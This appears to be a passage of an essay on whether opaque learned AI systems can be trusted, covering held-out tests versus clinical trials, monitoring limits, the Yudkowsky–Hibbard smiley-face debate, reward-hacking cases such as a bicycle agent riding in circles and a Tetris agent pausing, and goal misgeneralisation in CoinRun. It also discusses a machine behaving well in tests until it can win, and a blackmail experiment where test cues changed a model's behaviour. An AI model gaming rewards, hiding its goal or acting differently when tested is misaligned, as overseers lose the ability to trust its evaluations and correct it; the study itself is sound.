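Some treatments with convincing explanations did harm. Surgeons long tended to remove as much breast tissue as possible, believing this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer than in the comparison group, and more died. London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler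 models "a lethal prejudice", because patients suffer when doctors choose a less accurate model.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an explained decision is always safer. How far it supports opaque systems depends on whether they are tested as well as drugs are, and a held-out test is considerably weaker than a clinical trial. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, and researchers see what happens to the patients. In a held-out test, nobody acts on the program's output, and the score only measures how well that output matches answers already on record.

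A trial could have exposed the fault in the Pittsburgh asthma rule, which would have scored well on a held-out test, but patients would have been harmed. Suppose 200 patients with asthma and pneumonia were treated as the program advised, and another 200 received the usual intensive care. At the invented rates used earlier, about 50 patients in the first group would develop severe complications, compared with 10 in the second. Researchers could find the fault without reading the rule, as long as they looked at asthma patients separately, but by then about 40 people would have developed severe complications that the usual care would have prevented.

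London himself asks for much more than a held-out test. He wants developers to test a system on data from varied settings, find where its accuracy breaks down, and then run trials comparing it with the usual care. He also wants regulators to approve it only for the tasks it has passed, and hospitals to keep auditing it. In his view, the Pittsburgh program correctly predicted how patients with asthma would do under the hospital's existing care, and the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed care. This is a fair description of the fault, though the team noticed it because one of their models was readable.

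We also have more reason to expect a drug trial's results to hold elsewhere than a network's test results. Human bodies work much the same way in Pittsburgh and Lagos, so a painkiller that helps in one city will probably help in the other, even if nobody knows why. This isn't certain, since London admits that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials. But X-rays from two hospitals can differ in lettering, contrast and file format, and a network can depend on any of these. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, while developers retrain their models and would need to test each new version.

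Drug development shows why promising early results call for caution. According to London, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the last large trials before approval, fail there. The drugs that failed in phase III had all looked promising in earlier tests. A model's good score on held-out data is more like one of these early successes than a completed trial.

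### Narrow use and monitoring

Builders can't test everything, but they can try to keep a system within the conditions they did test. Let q be the share of cases in use that fall outside those conditions. Then

error in use = (1 − q) × e₁ + q × e₂

where e₁ is the error rate under the tested conditions and e₂ is the error rate outside them. Suppose tests show that e₁ is 1%. Nobody has measured e₂, which could be anything up to 100%. If 5% of cases are unfamiliar, the overall error rate could be as high as 6%. If the builders reduce that share to 0.5%, it can't be higher than about 1.5%.

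This answers the argument because the limit holds regardless of which rule the system has learned. It works for a machine that sorts bottles under a fixed lamp in a factory, but not for a translation app, which has to accept whatever people type.

Even in a narrow use, someone has to recognise which cases are unfamiliar. A hospital can restrict a program to one type of scanner, but it may not think to guard against a software update that changes how images are stored. MIRI quotes John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that safety methods depend on designers predicting all the circumstances of use, which he considered unrealistic. He was writing about safety engineering in general, including mathematical proofs that software is correct.

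Monitoring can catch some failures the designers missed, but it can overlook those that affect few people. Suppose a hospital checks 100 of a program's outputs each week and normally finds one error. If a new scanner raises the error rate to 20% for everybody, the checkers will find about 20 errors in the first week. If it does so for only one patient in 200, it will add about one error to the sample every ten weeks, which nobody is likely to notice. The patients affected may all have the same rare condition, so the program could often be wrong for that group while its overall error rate barely changes.

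Checking outputs also requires knowing the right answers soon enough to act on them. This is rarely a problem for a mislabelled holiday photograph, which can be corrected later, but an error involving a missile needs correcting immediately.

### People are opaque too

Nobody can read the rule a doctor follows either. London says that doctors constantly judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, using associations that other people can't inspect, and that equally qualified doctors might disagree. MIRI calls the human brain "mostly a black box". Yet people trust doctors, and a program is in one way easier to check, since a hospital can run it on ten thousand old cases, which would tire a doctor.

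One reason to trust the doctor more is the Dreyfus brothers' point that people with similar brains and upbringings generalise in similar ways. A sergeant who teaches a recruit to spot tanks doesn't know what goes on in the recruit's head. But even if every tank in the training photographs is under cloud, the recruit won't report a tank in an empty field on a cloudy day. The sergeant can predict this because he wouldn't report one either.

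Animals are less predictable in this way. During the Second World War, the Soviet army used Russian tanks to train dogs to attack German ones. Branwen says the dogs then sought out Russian tanks instead, because they recognised the fuel, which German tanks didn't use. This was only one of several reasons the programme failed, but it's a good example of a spurious cue that people are unlikely to think of, since they mostly identify tanks by sight.

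A learned system can differ from people at least as much as a dog does. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us, and that excellent results on one kind of task don't justify assuming wider abilities. For example, a neural system that Koehn and Knowles trained on legal text translated the German for "Look around you" as "Sughum gravecorn", though a person who can translate a German contract could surely translate that sentence.

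The comparison with doctors shows that opacity alone isn't a good reason to reject a system. It doesn't show that an opaque program deserves as much trust as an opaque person with the same test score, because people have much better grounds for predicting what the person will do next. But when people think alike, a whole profession can make the same mistake without anyone noticing, as surgeons did with breast cancer. A program that generalises differently might be useful for that reason.

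### What opacity adds

Systems that people understand also fail unexpectedly. In 1994, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because entries were missing from a table on the chip. The error in this human-designed chip cost Intel about $500 million, according to MIRI. If the argument proves only that some failures will be unforeseen, it applies to nearly every complicated machine, not just learned systems.

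But once people knew about the faulty table, they could work out which divisions it affected, and Intel could correct the table in later chips. By contrast, when a hospital in Indiana finds that a pneumonia detector does badly on its X-rays, the hospital can't tell from the low score what the network relied on, or whether retraining it on local X-rays will remove the fault or replace it with another.

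Poor data lead a system to learn a wrong rule, and opacity makes that rule harder to catch before the system goes into use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 systems have learned a dangerous rule and that tests catch 80 of these, leaving 20. If people could read the rules and spot half of the remaining faults, only ten dangerous systems would reach users, so opacity doubles the number. Better data that halved the number of wrong rules learned would do as much good as readable rules.

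The two remedies catch different faults, however. Reading can reveal a wrong rule even if it fits all the data anyone could collect, as the asthma rule fitted the records of any hospital with the same policy. But reading doesn't help if a wrong rule looks reasonable to everyone. And opacity does no harm of this kind if the system has learned the right rule.

### Smiles and smiley faces

The systems discussed so far only classify or translate. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. Developers often train these by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an *agent*, tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward.

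In 2001, Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines had learned into far more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might count a tiny smiley face as a smiling human, and fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

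In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it a contradiction that the machine in the story is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is different from classifying them the way people want. Any program can detect that two pictures differ by comparing them point by point, but whether they belong in the same class depends on somebody's purpose. If the army had wanted a weather detector and used the same photographs, a network that learned to detect tanks would have failed. He added that a network "the size of a planet" would have made the same mistake with the same examples.

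He supported this by counting the possible rules. A picture of two by two points, each black or white, can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those forms into "yes" and "no". If people label 12 of them, each of the other four could still be a "yes" or a "no", so 16 rules agree with every label. For a picture of 256 by 256 points, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures and even more possible rules, so any realistic set of labels leaves an enormous number of rules that fit it.

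The counting is correct, but it applies equally to children learning the word "cat" and to image networks that recognise new cats well. Both succeed because they strongly favour some rules over others. The counting therefore shows that every learner needs such preferences, but it doesn't show that a machine's preferences will be bad.

Hibbard (2006) replied that people largely agree on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he also no longer wanted to fix the machine's recognition of happiness in advance, but to let it keep learning. Language models have since made his position more plausible, because they use ordinary words much as people do. A current one would be unlikely to confuse a molecular smiley face with a happy person.

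That doesn't settle the dispute, because a machine can know what people mean by "happy" and still pursue something else. Yudkowsky thought rewarding agreement had the same flaw as rewarding smiles, since a powerful machine could build tiny speakers that played "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard would say that no intelligent machine could mistake these for human agreement. But if training had rewarded the sound of agreement, the machine might build the speakers even if it knew the difference. Neither man had an experiment that could show which outcome was more likely.

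### Good behaviour while a system is weak

Yudkowsky also claimed that a machine with the wrong goal could pass its tests. Suppose it has learned exactly which facial expressions people call smiles, and its goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. If it later became powerful enough to alter people's faces, it could produce smiles without making anyone happy.

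In this case, the change of conditions is the machine's own increase in power. Tests on the weak version can't include that change, and keeping the machine in familiar surroundings doesn't prevent it. The argument from opacity is therefore more serious for goal-pursuing systems than for an X-ray program, if those systems do gain much more power after testing.

In a 2003 message quoted by Hibbard (2003), Yudkowsky gave a second reason why a machine might behave well in tests. It would appear to work as long as it calculated that it couldn't win a fight. This is a much bigger claim, because the machine would have to understand its situation and hide its goal, whereas the network in the tank story only followed a rule that happened to fit. The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that signs of a test can affect what a model does, but not that the model was hiding a goal.

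### When the goal itself is wrong

Branwen thinks the tank story illustrates the smaller problem, in which careless data makes a system bad at its intended task. He is more concerned about systems that effectively pursue the wrong goal because somebody gave it to them.

One of his examples is a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. It earned a reward for getting closer but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Suppose each metre of progress earns one point. Riding 100 metres straight to the target earns 100 points. A circle that takes the bicycle ten metres closer and then ten metres back earns ten points per lap, so eleven laps earn 110 points and leave the bicycle no closer to the target than when it started.

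In another case, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it circled among them and never finished the race. A program that played Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game.

These failures differ from the tank story in that better data wouldn't have prevented them. The bicycle program had learned to do what earned points, and its designers didn't foresee the result even though the reward was a short rule that anyone could read. A more capable learner would only have found the loophole sooner. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Yudkowsky's term for a related problem, a "technical failure", in which the code for an AI's motives runs as written but "does not do what you think it does".

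Branwen is right that this is a separate problem, and that making a network readable wouldn't by itself produce a good goal. He has weaker evidence for his claim that wrong goals are far more common than seriously biased data. He gives a long list of examples, but most come from games, simulations and laboratory robots. He had earlier dismissed the danger of biased data partly because people couldn't list many deployed systems it had made useless, and his own list would not pass that test either.

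### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 and called it *goal misgeneralisation*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin.

In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. The obstacle layout varied between levels, so the agent had to learn to play well rather than memorise a sequence of jumps. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level.

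When the researchers moved the coin in even about 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test. The same remedy works for a classifier that relies on a spurious cue, but here it requires someone to suspect that the coin's position matters.

Two of the other experiments make it less likely that an agent has only a habit of moving right, rather than a goal. In one, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to the corner, even though each maze required a different route.

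In the other, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. In the test, there were plenty of keys and few chests, and the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

| Experiment | Rewarded goal | Always true in training | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | The coin was at the far right | Often ran past the coin to the end |
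| Maze | Reach the cheese | The cheese was in the upper right corner | Went to the corner |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Keys were scarcer than chests | Collected more keys than it could use |

The researchers planted these cues deliberately, and the agents were small, so the results don't show how often larger systems learn the wrong goal. They do confirm part of Yudkowsky's claim, that an agent can behave perfectly in training while pursuing something its builders didn't intend. They also partly answer Hibbard's charge of contradiction. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent still navigated skilfully, but to the wrong place, and a more skilful agent with the same goal would have got there more often.

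Opacity matters here because both goals earned the same training score, so nobody could tell from the score which one the agent had learned. Anyone who could have read "get to the right-hand end" in the agent's parameters would have known what the agent would do before moving the coin.
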